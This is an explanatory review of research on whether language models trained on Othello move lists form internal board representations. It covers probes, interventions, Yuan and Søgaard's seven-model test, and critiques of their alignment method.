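# Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis: Yuan and Søgaard's 2025 test across seven language models

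## What did the earlier Othello studies claim, and why test them again?

The Othello world model hypothesis is the claim that a language model trained only on Othello move sequences forms an internal representation of the game, including the board. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, usually the next piece of a text. Some researchers think such networks store a very long list of correlations between words, while others think they come to represent the things the words are about. A board game is better than ordinary text for testing this, because a short program can compute the true position after every move, and researchers can then look for a representation of that position inside the network. With ordinary text, nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a paragraph.

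The hypothesis goes back to *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023. Li and colleagues borrowed the approach from earlier work on chess transcripts. They picked Othello because its rules are simpler, though it still has far too many possible games to memorise. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested the claim again on seven language models. They thought the earlier evidence was weaker than it looked.

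### From the board to a list of moves

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 by 8 board. Each disc has a black side and a white side. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D5 and E4 and white on D4 and E5, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places one disc on an empty square and must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) runs from the new disc to another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips every outflanked disc. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player who cannot outflank a disc forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reduce legality to three conditions: the square is empty, the move outflanks at least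 one disc, and it is the player's turn.

Flipping is what makes the game useful for this research. Take the opening that *Rules and notation*, a chapter from an Othello handbook, uses to teach the rules:

| Move | Player and square | Discs that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black plays F5 | E5 turns black |
| 2 | White plays F6 | E5 turns white |
| 3 | Black plays E6 | E5 turns black |
| 4 | White plays F4 | F5 and E4 turn white |

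After the moves F5, F6, E6, F4, the disc that Black placed on F5 is white. The disc on E5 has changed colour three times, although E5 is not in the move list. Someone who has only the list must replay the game to know the board state, meaning which of the 64 squares are empty, black or white. The list also omits forfeited turns, so in some games they must replay the moves even to know who moves next.

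Li and colleagues gave their model only this list. They treated each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, or tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58. The network began with random weights, so it started with no information that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board.

### Othello-GPT

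The model, which Li and colleagues called Othello-GPT, is a small, eight-layer network similar to those behind chatbots. For each position in the move sequence, each layer computes a vector of 512 numbers that represents the game up to that point. The model uses the last layer's vector to score each of the 60 possible next moves.

They trained it on two datasets. CHAMPIONSHIP combines two online archives of human games, with 7,605 and 132,921 games. SYNTHETIC holds about 24 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, 20 million of them for training. They then checked whether the model's top choice for the next move was legal in games outside the training set. It was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on SYNTHETIC, 5.17% after training on CHAMPIONSHIP, and 93.29% without training. The two training sets differ in kind of play as well as in size, by a factor of more than a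 hundred, so the gap between the first two error rates has no single obvious cause.

The 0.01% error rate makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it counts only the model's top choice. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that a SYNTHETIC-trained Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This probability stays low but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

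Li and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised its games. Black has four possible opening moves, and they built a new training set of 20 million games, leaving out all games that began with one of the four. This removes a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. The retrained model's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, on sequences that were not in its training set. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may well have occurred in training. But the model receives only moves, so memorised move sequences would not have helped.

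### Reading the board with probes

Accurate predictions don't show how the model makes them, so Li and colleagues used probes to examine its internal representations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from these representations, in this case the state of one square. The researcher runs the model on many games, collects its internal vectors, and pairs each with the true state of the square. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the pairs and tests it on the rest to measure how often it errs.

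They tried two kinds. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the 512-number vector and *W* a table of weights. Each of the three answers (black, white, empty) gets a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)): it first forms a set of intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and only then weighs them into an answer. The extra step lets it combine facts in ways a single weighted sum cannot. It also brings a risk, because a strong enough probe could work out the board by itself from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on an untrained network as a control. These were their lowest error rates across the eight layers:

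| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| CHAMPIONSHIP | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| SYNTHETIC | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Nonlinear probes on the seventh layer of an untrained network are wrong about 26% of the time, so even that network carries some information about the moves. At the same layer of the trained SYNTHETIC model, their error drops to 1.7%. Linear probes hardly improve with training, and their error never falls below 20%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

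However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore used an intervention, which changes a model's representations during a computation to see whether its output changes as predicted. They took a partial game and chose one disc to recolour. They adjusted the model's vector for the latest move in many small steps, each chosen to bring the probe's reading closer to the edited board, and repeated this at every layer from the fourth onward. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the model's *N* highest-ranked moves, and counted the illegal moves in the ranking and the legal ones missing from it.

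Over 1,000 cases, the model made an average of 0.12 such errors per case, compared with 2.68 when its original, unedited predictions were scored against the edited board. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more telling because no training game contains such a board. The model therefore cannot have matched it to a memorized position and has to derive legal moves from the edited board.

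### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, soon overturned the finding that the representation was nonlinear. They kept the SYNTHETIC model's weights and changed only the probe's labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the view of the player to move (relative coding), whereas Li and colleagues had labelled it black or white (absolute coding).

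This small change is decisive for a linear probe. Suppose one direction in the model's vector grows whenever the disc on C4 belongs to the player to move. A large value then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for "black" has to give this direction one fixed weight, so it will be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's. A nonlinear probe can combine the direction with whose turn it is to recover the colour, which would explain why it had done so much better.

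The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues were at most 75.0% accurate with absolute coding (black or white). With relative coding, their accuracy ranged from 90.9% at the worst layer to 99.6% at the best. The best result was higher than the 98.7% that the nonlinear probe reached with absolute coding.

Interventions became simpler too. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a scaled copy of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the model's vector at each layer, instead of making a series of small adjustments. Measured against the edited board, the model's moves then had 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors compared with 2.73. The simpler method provides better evidence because a long optimisation against a probe might change the vector in strange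 ways and succeed for reasons unrelated to the square. Adding a single known direction makes that much less likely.

The second study strengthened the evidence that the model represents the board, but it overturned the claim that this representation is essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. That is fair for the measurements, since black and white are hard to read linearly, but the conclusion about the model had to change.

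Nanda and colleagues also reported a result that fits the hypothesis less well. If the model works out its moves from the board, the full board should be in place at an earlier layer than the legal moves. They compared the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the model's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The results were similar when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only those squares that make the legal moves legal.

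One possible explanation is that late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are playable, a cruder rule about an empty square and its surroundings is enough. But the model still uses its board representation at this stage, since interventions after move 30 still worked, with 0.112 errors per case compared with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, and that only one of them uses the board representation.

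### A stricter definition and three complaints

Yuan and Søgaard define a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, which is a mapping that preserves the relations between things. A street plan is a homomorphism in this loose sense because streets that cross in the town also cross on paper, whereas an alphabetical index of the same streets doesn't preserve those relations. For Othello, squares in one line on the board would need counterparts inside the network that are related in a matching way, and a move would have to change the network's internal picture as it changes the board. Because the definition says only "ideally", it leaves open how far a network's mapping can fall short of a homomorphism and still count as a world model.

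Yuan and Søgaard criticize probes for three reasons. First, probes may pick up spurious correlations. Second, they don't show the overall arrangement of the board, because each one deals with a single square. Third, they don't capture the spatial relations between squares.

The worry about spurious correlations is well supported outside Othello. Yuan and Søgaard cite *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, which Søgaard co-wrote with Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and others. It re-examined a classifier that seemed to extract protected personal attributes from a network meant to be free of them, and found that the classifier generalised poorly even to new samples of the same kind of data. More recently, *Probing the Probes* (2025) reported that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany a concept but aren't causally necessary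 for it. In Othello itself, Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a record of who placed which disc, with no flips, accounts for the linear probe's score on black and white, though not for its much higher score in relative coding.

But the complaint doesn't account for the interventions, which both earlier studies included because probes alone show only correlation. If the probe for C4 had picked up some accident of the training games, such as recent play nearby, pushing the model's vector in that direction would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of a board with a different disc on C4. In both studies it did so almost without error, and in Li and colleagues' study it also worked on boards that never occur in play.

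The two spatial complaints are correct about accuracy scores. Renaming the 64 squares at random and training 64 probes on the new names would leave the scores exactly the same, so the scores cannot show which squares are adjacent. The probes' weights can carry that information, because each probe amounts to a direction in the model's 512-dimensional space and the 64 directions can be compared. Li and colleagues plotted these directions in an appendix and found a rough image of the grid. They were rightly cautious about it, because the untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid and correlations between neighbouring squares might produce the shape. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the analysis in two dimensions with the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues and obtained a clearer result, with neighbouring squares next to each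 other and the rows and columns in roughly straight lines.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg train a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each state ("mine", "yours" or empty), and a rule for combining them, instead of a separate direction for every pairing of square and state. It reads the board with 99% accuracy using little more than half the parameters of the ordinary linear probes. When plotted, the square vectors form a curved surface that shows the order of the rows and columns, although the probe had no information about which squares are neighbours. Interventions through this probe also bring the errors close to zero. Yuan and Søgaard could not have known these results in March 2025, but they mean that the pair's objection applies to one way of using probes rather than to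 probing in general.

The earlier interventions also provide evidence about spatial relations. Changing one disc alters which moves are legal elsewhere on the lines through its square, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. Its later layers must therefore connect squares that share a line, whatever the geometry of the probes.

Yuan and Søgaard also understate the result they set out to improve on, giving the error of Nanda and colleagues' probes as "less than 10%". The error was 9.1% at the worst layer but 0.4% at the best, so a reader who knows the earlier work only through the 2025 paper will think there was far more room for improvement than there was.

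A better reason for testing the hypothesis again is that every trained network in the two studies had the same GPT design. Nanda and colleagues even reused a network that Li and colleagues had trained, though *MetaOthello* (2026) has since reproduced the relative-coding result on newly trained Othello models. In early 2025, it was still unclear whether the board representation was peculiar to that design or whether other language models would also form one from the same records. If they did, one could also ask whether their representations agree with each other. Yuan and Søgaard studied both questions and presented their answers as a poster at an ICLR 2025 workshop on world models.

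## Can seven different language models learn legal moves from game records alone?

All seven models can learn legal moves from game records if they are trained on enough games. Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on the full SYNTHETIC dataset, and each model's top prediction for the next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The models made far more mistakes when trained on fewer games or on games by human players, and some of the differences between the models are hard to explain.

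### Seven models, one type of network

All seven models are Transformers, a type of network in which each layer updates the vector for each position with information from other positions. GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only, like Othello-GPT, which means they have a single stack of layers in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, in which one stack processes the input and a second uses the result to generate the output one item at a time. The experiment's comparison "across architectures" is therefore between these two kinds of Transformer.

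The comparison is even narrower for BART, because Yuan and Søgaard gave its encoder only the first move of each game and left the rest to the decoder. The four possible opening moves are equivalent by symmetry, so the encoder received almost no information and BART worked much like a decoder-only model.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues covered a wider range of designs. They trained a Transformer, two older recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and two newer state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) on 20 million Othello games. The recurrent and state-space models read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. Each model's top choice was legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time, so a network doesn't need to be a Transformer to learn legal moves from a very large set of games.

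Yuan and Søgaard's models also differ in size. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million, and Mistral has about 7 billion.

### More games, fewer illegal moves

Yuan and Søgaard prepared two versions of each model, one with prior training on ordinary text ("pretrained") and one without. They trained both versions on 2,000 games, 20,000 games and all of CHAMPIONSHIP, and on five sizes of SYNTHETIC: 2,000, 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million games, and the full set. They kept back the last 20,000 games of each dataset, half for validation and half for testing. The one-hop error is the share of test cases in which the model's top choice for the next move is illegal. These are the errors (in %) of four models without prior language training:

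| Model | CHAMPIONSHIP, 2,000 games | CHAMPIONSHIP, 20,000 games | CHAMPIONSHIP, full | SYNTHETIC, 2,000 games | SYNTHETIC, 20,000 games | SYNTHETIC, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.8 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 49.2 | 26.8 | <0.1 |
| BART | 25.2 | 16.6 | 4.7 | 73.6 | 31.7 | <0.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 23.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 35.6 | 23.7 | <0.1 |
| Mistral | 22.1 | 14.8 | 4.2 | 48.2 | 34.4 | <0.1 |

A full game has about 60 moves, so an error rate of 5.6% means roughly three illegal moves per game, while a rate below 0.1% means fewer than one illegal move every 16 games.

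After training on the full CHAMPIONSHIP dataset, the 14 versions have errors ranging from 3.3% to 13.7%. Twelve fall between 3.3% and 7.0%, close to the 5.17% that Li and colleagues reported for Othello-GPT. The pretrained versions of GPT-2 and BART have higher errors.

The low errors on the full SYNTHETIC dataset must come from its size, since random play doesn't make the task easier. When the training sets are equal in size, at 2,000 and 20,000 games, the error is lower on the human games in CHAMPIONSHIP in 27 of the 28 comparisons. Human players favour good moves and familiar openings, so their test games probably resemble their training games more closely.

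With 2 million SYNTHETIC games, the models still have error rates of 7.6% to 16.6%. The full dataset is about ten times larger and brings every model below 0.1%. This steep drop might mean that the models moved from rough regularities to something close to the real rule, but there are no results between the two sizes to show how the change happened. Yuan and Søgaard also used default training settings. If these fixed the number of passes through the data, the models trained on more games also received more weight updates, which could account for part of the improvement.

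### Design, size and prior language training

Neither Transformer design is consistently more accurate. On the full CHAMPIONSHIP dataset, the encoder-decoder models without prior language training have errors of 3.6% to 4.7%, and the decoder-only models have errors of 4.2% to 5.7%. With only 2,000 SYNTHETIC games, encoder-decoder models have both the lowest error of the seven (Flan-T5) and the two highest (BART and T5).

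Larger models do better when the design stays the same. When Yuan and Søgaard trained small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5 on 20,000 games, the error fell with size on both datasets, and it fell further on SYNTHETIC. They also cite the good results of Mistral and Flan-T5 as evidence that size helps, but comparisons between model families are less consistent. LLaMA-2 is far larger than GPT-2, yet without prior language training it has a higher error on 20,000 SYNTHETIC games (35.4% against 26.8%) and almost the same error on the full CHAMPIONSHIP dataset (5.7% against 5.6%).

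Prior language training usually makes the results worse. Excluding the full SYNTHETIC dataset, where every model's error is below 0.1%, the pretrained version of a model has a higher error than its counterpart without pretraining in 38 of 49 comparisons, a lower error in ten, and the same error in one. The harm can persist even with a lot of data. On the full CHAMPIONSHIP dataset, prior language training raises GPT-2's error from 5.6% to 13.6% and BART's from 4.7% to 13.7%. Mistral is the main exception, as pretraining lowers its error in five of seven comparisons.

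In a separate test, Yuan and Søgaard increased the SYNTHETIC training set in steps from 2,000 to 32,000 games. GPT-2, BART and Flan-T5 improved faster without prior language training, especially up to 12,000 games. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may interfere with learning the rules. *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, a later study by Chen, Yuan, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), also found little benefit from language training. They trained BERT, another Transformer, on about 20,000 human games. Its next move was legal 92.9% of the time when it started from scratch and 92.4% when it started from language training.

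It is unclear what "non-pretrained" means for LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Yuan and Søgaard trained these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large table of weights *W* fixed and trains only two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, so that the network computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* held the published weights, the "non-pretrained" models had already been trained on language. If *W* held random numbers, the models had to learn Othello through *A* and *B* while *W* stayed random, which is a very different experiment from training all of GPT-2. Yuan and Søgaard don't explain which they did, so the results for these two models are weak evidence about the effect of language training.

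Yuan and Søgaard also report a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and some of the figures are odd. The error of pretrained Flan-T5 rises from 25.4% with 20,000 SYNTHETIC games to 45.0% with 200,000, then drops to 8.7% with 2 million. The error of BART without pretraining rises from 14.2% with 200,000 games to 16.3% with 2 million. More data should not make a model this much worse at the same task, so chance or a training problem is the more likely cause. Chen and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's accuracy varied widely between runs on the same number of games, so chance can have a large effect. Differences of a few points are therefore not enough to rank the models, but the overall effect of more data is too large and consistent to be an accident.

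### Two moves in a row

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models to generate two moves in a row. The two-hop error was much higher, at 2.8% to 6.2% after training on the full SYNTHETIC dataset and 21.9% to 37.2% on the full CHAMPIONSHIP dataset.

Two-hop error is bound to be higher than one-hop error, because two moves give a model two chances to fail. GPT-2 without prior language training has a one-hop error of 5.6% on the full CHAMPIONSHIP dataset. If the two steps were independent and equally hard, the two-hop error would be about 10.9% (1 − 0.944 × 0.944). The reported two-hop error is 28.1%, which would require the second move to be illegal about 24% of the time after a legal first move. The gap is proportionally larger on the full SYNTHETIC dataset, where two steps with errors below 0.1% should give a two-hop error below 0.2%, but the lowest reported two-hop error is 14 times 0.2%.

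Yuan and Søgaard read this as a limit on planning. They introduced the two-move test to examine "strategic, long-term planning", and conclude that a one-move test does not capture the deeper decisions that good play requires. But the score only measures whether moves are legal, so a program that chose legal moves at random would make no errors without planning. The SYNTHETIC games also contain no strategy to learn.

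It is also hard to see why the second move should be so difficult. The natural way to get two moves is to add the model's first move to the list and run the model again, so the second step is another one-hop prediction. A model trained on the full SYNTHETIC dataset almost always picks a legal first move, and random games contain every kind of legal move, so the new position should be no harder than those in the one-hop test.

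The formula in the paper fits this step-by-step procedure, but the description of the test is too short to confirm it. The models may have had to produce both moves at once, or the scoring may have introduced errors. For example, when only the last move of a game remains, there is no second move. If such cases counted as errors, they would add about one error in 60 cases, or 1.7%, which would be a large part of the SYNTHETIC figures.

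The Flan-T5 results are another reason to be cautious about the two-hop test. With 20,000 CHAMPIONSHIP games, the versions with and without prior language training both have a one-hop error of 4.8%, but the two-hop error is 31.8% with that training and 20.8% without it. Until someone repeats the test and fully describes the procedure, the two-hop results are poor evidence about whether the models plan ahead or represent the board.

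### What legal moves reveal about the board

As with Othello-GPT, memorised move lists cannot explain the near-perfect results on the full SYNTHETIC dataset. Predicting the same few squares each time cannot explain them either, because the legal squares change with every move. The models must have learned how earlier moves determine which later moves are legal, but these results don't show how much of the board they represent.

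Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show the problem. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one-seventh uses no information about the position, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of possible positions because columns are rarely full. Othello is a much stricter test, but different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves, and a model that only predicts the next move has little need to distinguish them.

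There is some evidence that models take advantage of this. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues further trained a model that had learned to predict Othello moves, so that it would output the whole board. The board it produced was often wrong in places, but it frequently had the same legal moves as the true board.

Results on human games are even weaker evidence. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello models of Li and colleagues by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The SYNTHETIC model went on to produce almost perfect games, while the CHAMPIONSHIP model failed immediately. For most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, the CHAMPIONSHIP model also failed to treat the two as equivalent. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can have near-perfect legality while probably relying on memorised patterns in familiar sequences. "Near-perfect" overstates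 the legality of a model whose top choice is illegal about once in 20 moves, but the move-replacement test does show that its success depends on familiar games.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found the same dependence in chess models that rarely make mistakes on ordinary games. They trained 24 models, and those with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games. They then played each model against an opponent that looked for legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, the opponent succeeded in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training set. Its success rate was 67% after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60. Training on random games did not prevent these failures in chess, since the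 opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million of them.

Yuan and Søgaard measured legality only on ordinary games from the dataset used in training. Their CHAMPIONSHIP models may therefore share the weakness that detours exposed in Othello-GPT. Even the SYNTHETIC models, with errors below 0.1%, may fail in positions that a determined opponent could find.

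## Do the seven models represent the game in the same way?

The models may well represent the game in similar ways, but Yuan and Søgaard's experiment is too weak to show this. They found that the final layers of several pairs of models were highly similar, and they describe this as similarity in the board features the models learned. However, they didn't measure how similar two models would look by chance, and their method doesn't isolate board features. Later Othello studies suggest that both limitations matter.

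### From matching words to matching games

Comparing two models' vectors number by number doesn't work because each network learns its own coordinates during training. The fifth number in GPT-2's vector has no special connection to the fifth number in BART's, even if both networks store the same facts. Representation alignment therefore fits a linear map from one model's representations to another's and measures how closely the two sets match after mapping.

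The method comes from machine translation. A network can learn a vector for each word from large amounts of text, and words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) used a small dictionary to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to another's. The right translation was among the top five candidates for almost 90% of words between English and Spanish.

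Later researchers got better results by allowing only orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect the vectors and keep all distances and angles the same. Finding the best such map is known as the Procrustes problem. Let the columns of *X* be model A's vectors and the columns of *Y* be model B's vectors for the same items. The aim is to find the orthogonal *W* that makes ‖*WX* − *Y*‖, the total mismatch after mapping, as small as possible. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, give the exact solution:

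*W* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *YX*ᵀ

The table *YX*ᵀ shows how strongly each number in model B's vectors goes together with each number in model A's. The decomposition breaks the table into pairs of directions, one from each model, ranked by how strongly they are connected. *W* then rotates each of A's directions onto the paired direction in B.

In the supervised version of their test, Yuan and Søgaard took two models' final-layer vectors for the same moments in 1,000 games. They used Procrustes to fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's, refined it, and measured how well the vectors matched by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

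The unsupervised version needs no known pairs. In Conneau and colleagues' procedure, a discriminator network learns to tell model A's mapped vectors from model B's real ones, while the map learns to make them harder to tell apart. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlap, the procedure takes pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and applies Procrustes to them. In English-to-Italian translation, this found the right word for 66.2% of English words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a real dictionary.

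Translation researchers could check these results against known translations. The equivalent in Othello would be to check whether GPT-2's mapped vector for a given moment is closer to BART's vector for that moment than to BART's vectors for other moments. An average cosine can't show this, since it would also be high if all the vectors were close to each other.

### Seven pairs out of 21

Yuan and Søgaard report scores for seven pairs of models, ranging from 69.2% to 97.2%. The pair GPT-2 and BART scores 93.1% on SYNTHETIC in the supervised version. BART was working much like a decoder-only model, so this score is weaker evidence of agreement between two Transformer designs than it appears.

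Seven models form 21 pairs, so two-thirds of the possible comparisons are missing, including every pair with Flan-T5. In a separate comparison, Yuan and Søgaard aligned the layers of GPT-2 with those of Flan-T5 and displayed the scores as a heat map. This comparison is valuable because it includes layers other than the final one, but it covers only one pair of models.

They also plotted the vectors from a single game in two dimensions, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. One game can only illustrate a pattern. Those directions may also just reflect how far the game has gone, in which case any two models that encode the move number could produce similar plots.

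A bigger problem is that the aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games. On SYNTHETIC, their top choice for the next move was illegal about 27% to 38% of the time. Models that fail so often probably don't reliably use a complete board representation, and may instead have learned the same rough regularities. Yuan and Søgaard did not align the nearly error-free models trained on the full SYNTHETIC dataset, although these are the most likely to have learned the rules.

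The unsupervised scores are sometimes higher than the supervised ones, which is strange. For BART and Mistral, the score is 97.2% without known pairs and 79.1% with them. If all vectors have the same magnitude, the Procrustes solution gives the highest average cosine any orthogonal map can reach on the pairs used to fit it, so a map fitted without those pairs should not score 18 points higher on them.

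The two scores may therefore come from different pairs of vectors. Conneau and colleagues chose between maps by averaging the cosine over pairs that the method itself had matched. That is reasonable for choosing a map, but a vector will usually be close to its nearest neighbour even when the neighbour belongs to a different moment in a different game. Yuan and Søgaard's pseudo-code doesn't make clear which pairs they scored. They also don't explain how they handled vectors of different lengths, though GPT-2's smallest version uses 768 numbers per vector and Mistral uses 4,096.

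### How similar are unrelated vectors?

Two models can have a very high average cosine even if they share no information about the game. Suppose that each model produces a vector of two numbers at four moments:

| Moment | Model A | Model B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (10, 1) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | 1.00 |

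The four cosines average 0.99. But the first number never changes, so it carries no information about the moment, and the second numbers are uncorrelated. Subtracting each model's average vector, which is called centring, leaves only the second numbers. The four cosines are then 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero.

Real language models can behave like this. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that in GPT-2's last layer, any two words have an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces much of this similarity to a few of the 768 numbers in each vector. In one layer, three of them account for about 97% of the average cosine. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports cosines above 0.90 between the words of a test sentence in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, but the vectors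 in the two larger versions were spread out evenly.

These measurements come from models of ordinary text, so they don't show how large the effect was in the Othello models. Centring the vectors would have removed any constant part. This step was already familiar from work on word vectors, and *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) describes doing it before alignment. Yuan and Søgaard don't report whether they centred theirs.

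Even with centred vectors, fitting a map raises the score. An orthogonal map between vectors of 768 numbers has almost 295,000 adjustable angles, and the fit will use some of them to match noise. Chawla, Hall and Lovato measured this effect in *MetaOthello*, where they aligned sets of 192 vectors with 512 numbers each. Randomly shuffled vectors had an average cosine of about 0.03 before alignment and 0.68 after it. The lowest score in Yuan and Søgaard's table, 69.2%, therefore can't count as high similarity by itself. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.68, though, because the baseline depends on the number and length of the vectors and on whether the scored pairs were also used for fitting.

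The usual remedy is a shuffled control. The researcher shuffles only model B's vectors, so that they no longer correspond to the same moments as model A's, and repeats the whole procedure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this control to correct the score. They find a threshold *c* that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed, set all scores below it to zero, and rescale the rest as (score − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If *c* were 0.50 for GPT-2 and BART, their 93.1% would become 86%. If *c* were 0.90, it would become 31%. Without the control, we can't tell which corrected score is closer to the truth.

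Othello also needs a stricter shuffle. If two models tracked only the number of moves played, their representations would match on true pairs but not on fully shuffled ones, so they would pass the ordinary control. Shuffling only among moments with the same move number would prevent this, because the shuffled pairs would then match too. An untrained network would be another useful baseline. Yuan and Søgaard report neither a shuffled nor an untrained control for their alignments, although their introduction mentions the untrained network that Li and colleagues used to check their probes.

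Controls changed the conclusions when Gröger and colleagues re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world. Wider networks scored higher on several similarity measures even when their representations were unrelated. Deeper networks also scored higher when researchers reported the best match among all pairs of layers, because having more pairs makes a high score by chance more likely. After the researchers corrected for these effects, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, including Procrustes, but remained for measures of whether two networks give each item the same nearest neighbours.

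You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they computed the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap survived correction and generally grew with the networks' capacity. When they also required the linked items to be the same distance apart in both networks, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Their networks process images, video and text, so the results don't settle anything about Othello. But they suggest that Yuan and Søgaard could have found real agreement by using a different measure. Comparing neighbours would also better suit their definition of a world model, which is about preserving relations. Its baseline is also low and predictable. If each of 1,000 moments has ten nearest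 neighbours, unrelated models will agree on about 1% of them.

### Shared moves or a shared board

Even a well-controlled match between final layers would not show what the models share. Each model computes its scores for the next move directly from the final layer's vector. In SYNTHETIC, every legal move is equally likely, so a good model's final vector needs to separate legal from illegal moves. If two models do this well, their final vectors would probably align to some extent, even if one model tracked the board and the other used rules of thumb.

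The alignment procedure doesn't use the state of any square, so a high score can't show that the common features describe the board. Middle layers would be a better place to look, because the model hasn't finished computing its next move there. Another test would compare points in games that have the same legal moves but different boards. If two models represented the differences between these boards in the same way, shared predictions for the next move could not explain the similarity.

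### Adding pictures of the board

Chen and colleagues, including Yuan and Søgaard, published a follow-up in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They used 25,657 games from the website eOthello, about 20,500 of them for training, and compared four networks. Othello-GPT and BERT received only moves, while ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, received only a picture of the current board. VisOthello, a new model, received the moves and a picture of the board at each step.

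The pictures helped a little. With 1,000 training games and no earlier general training, VisOthello's next move was legal 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for BERT. With the full training set, VisOthello reached 93.8%, about one percentage point above BERT. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn from fewer games when they also have pictures. However, the part of VisOthello that processes images had already trained on the full set of about 20,000 games, so the 91.3% result reflects more than 1,000 games of training.

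Yuan and Søgaard trained each model three times per setting. With 5,000 games, Othello-GPT chose legal moves 66.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The alignment scores come from only one of these runs, so small differences between them mean little.

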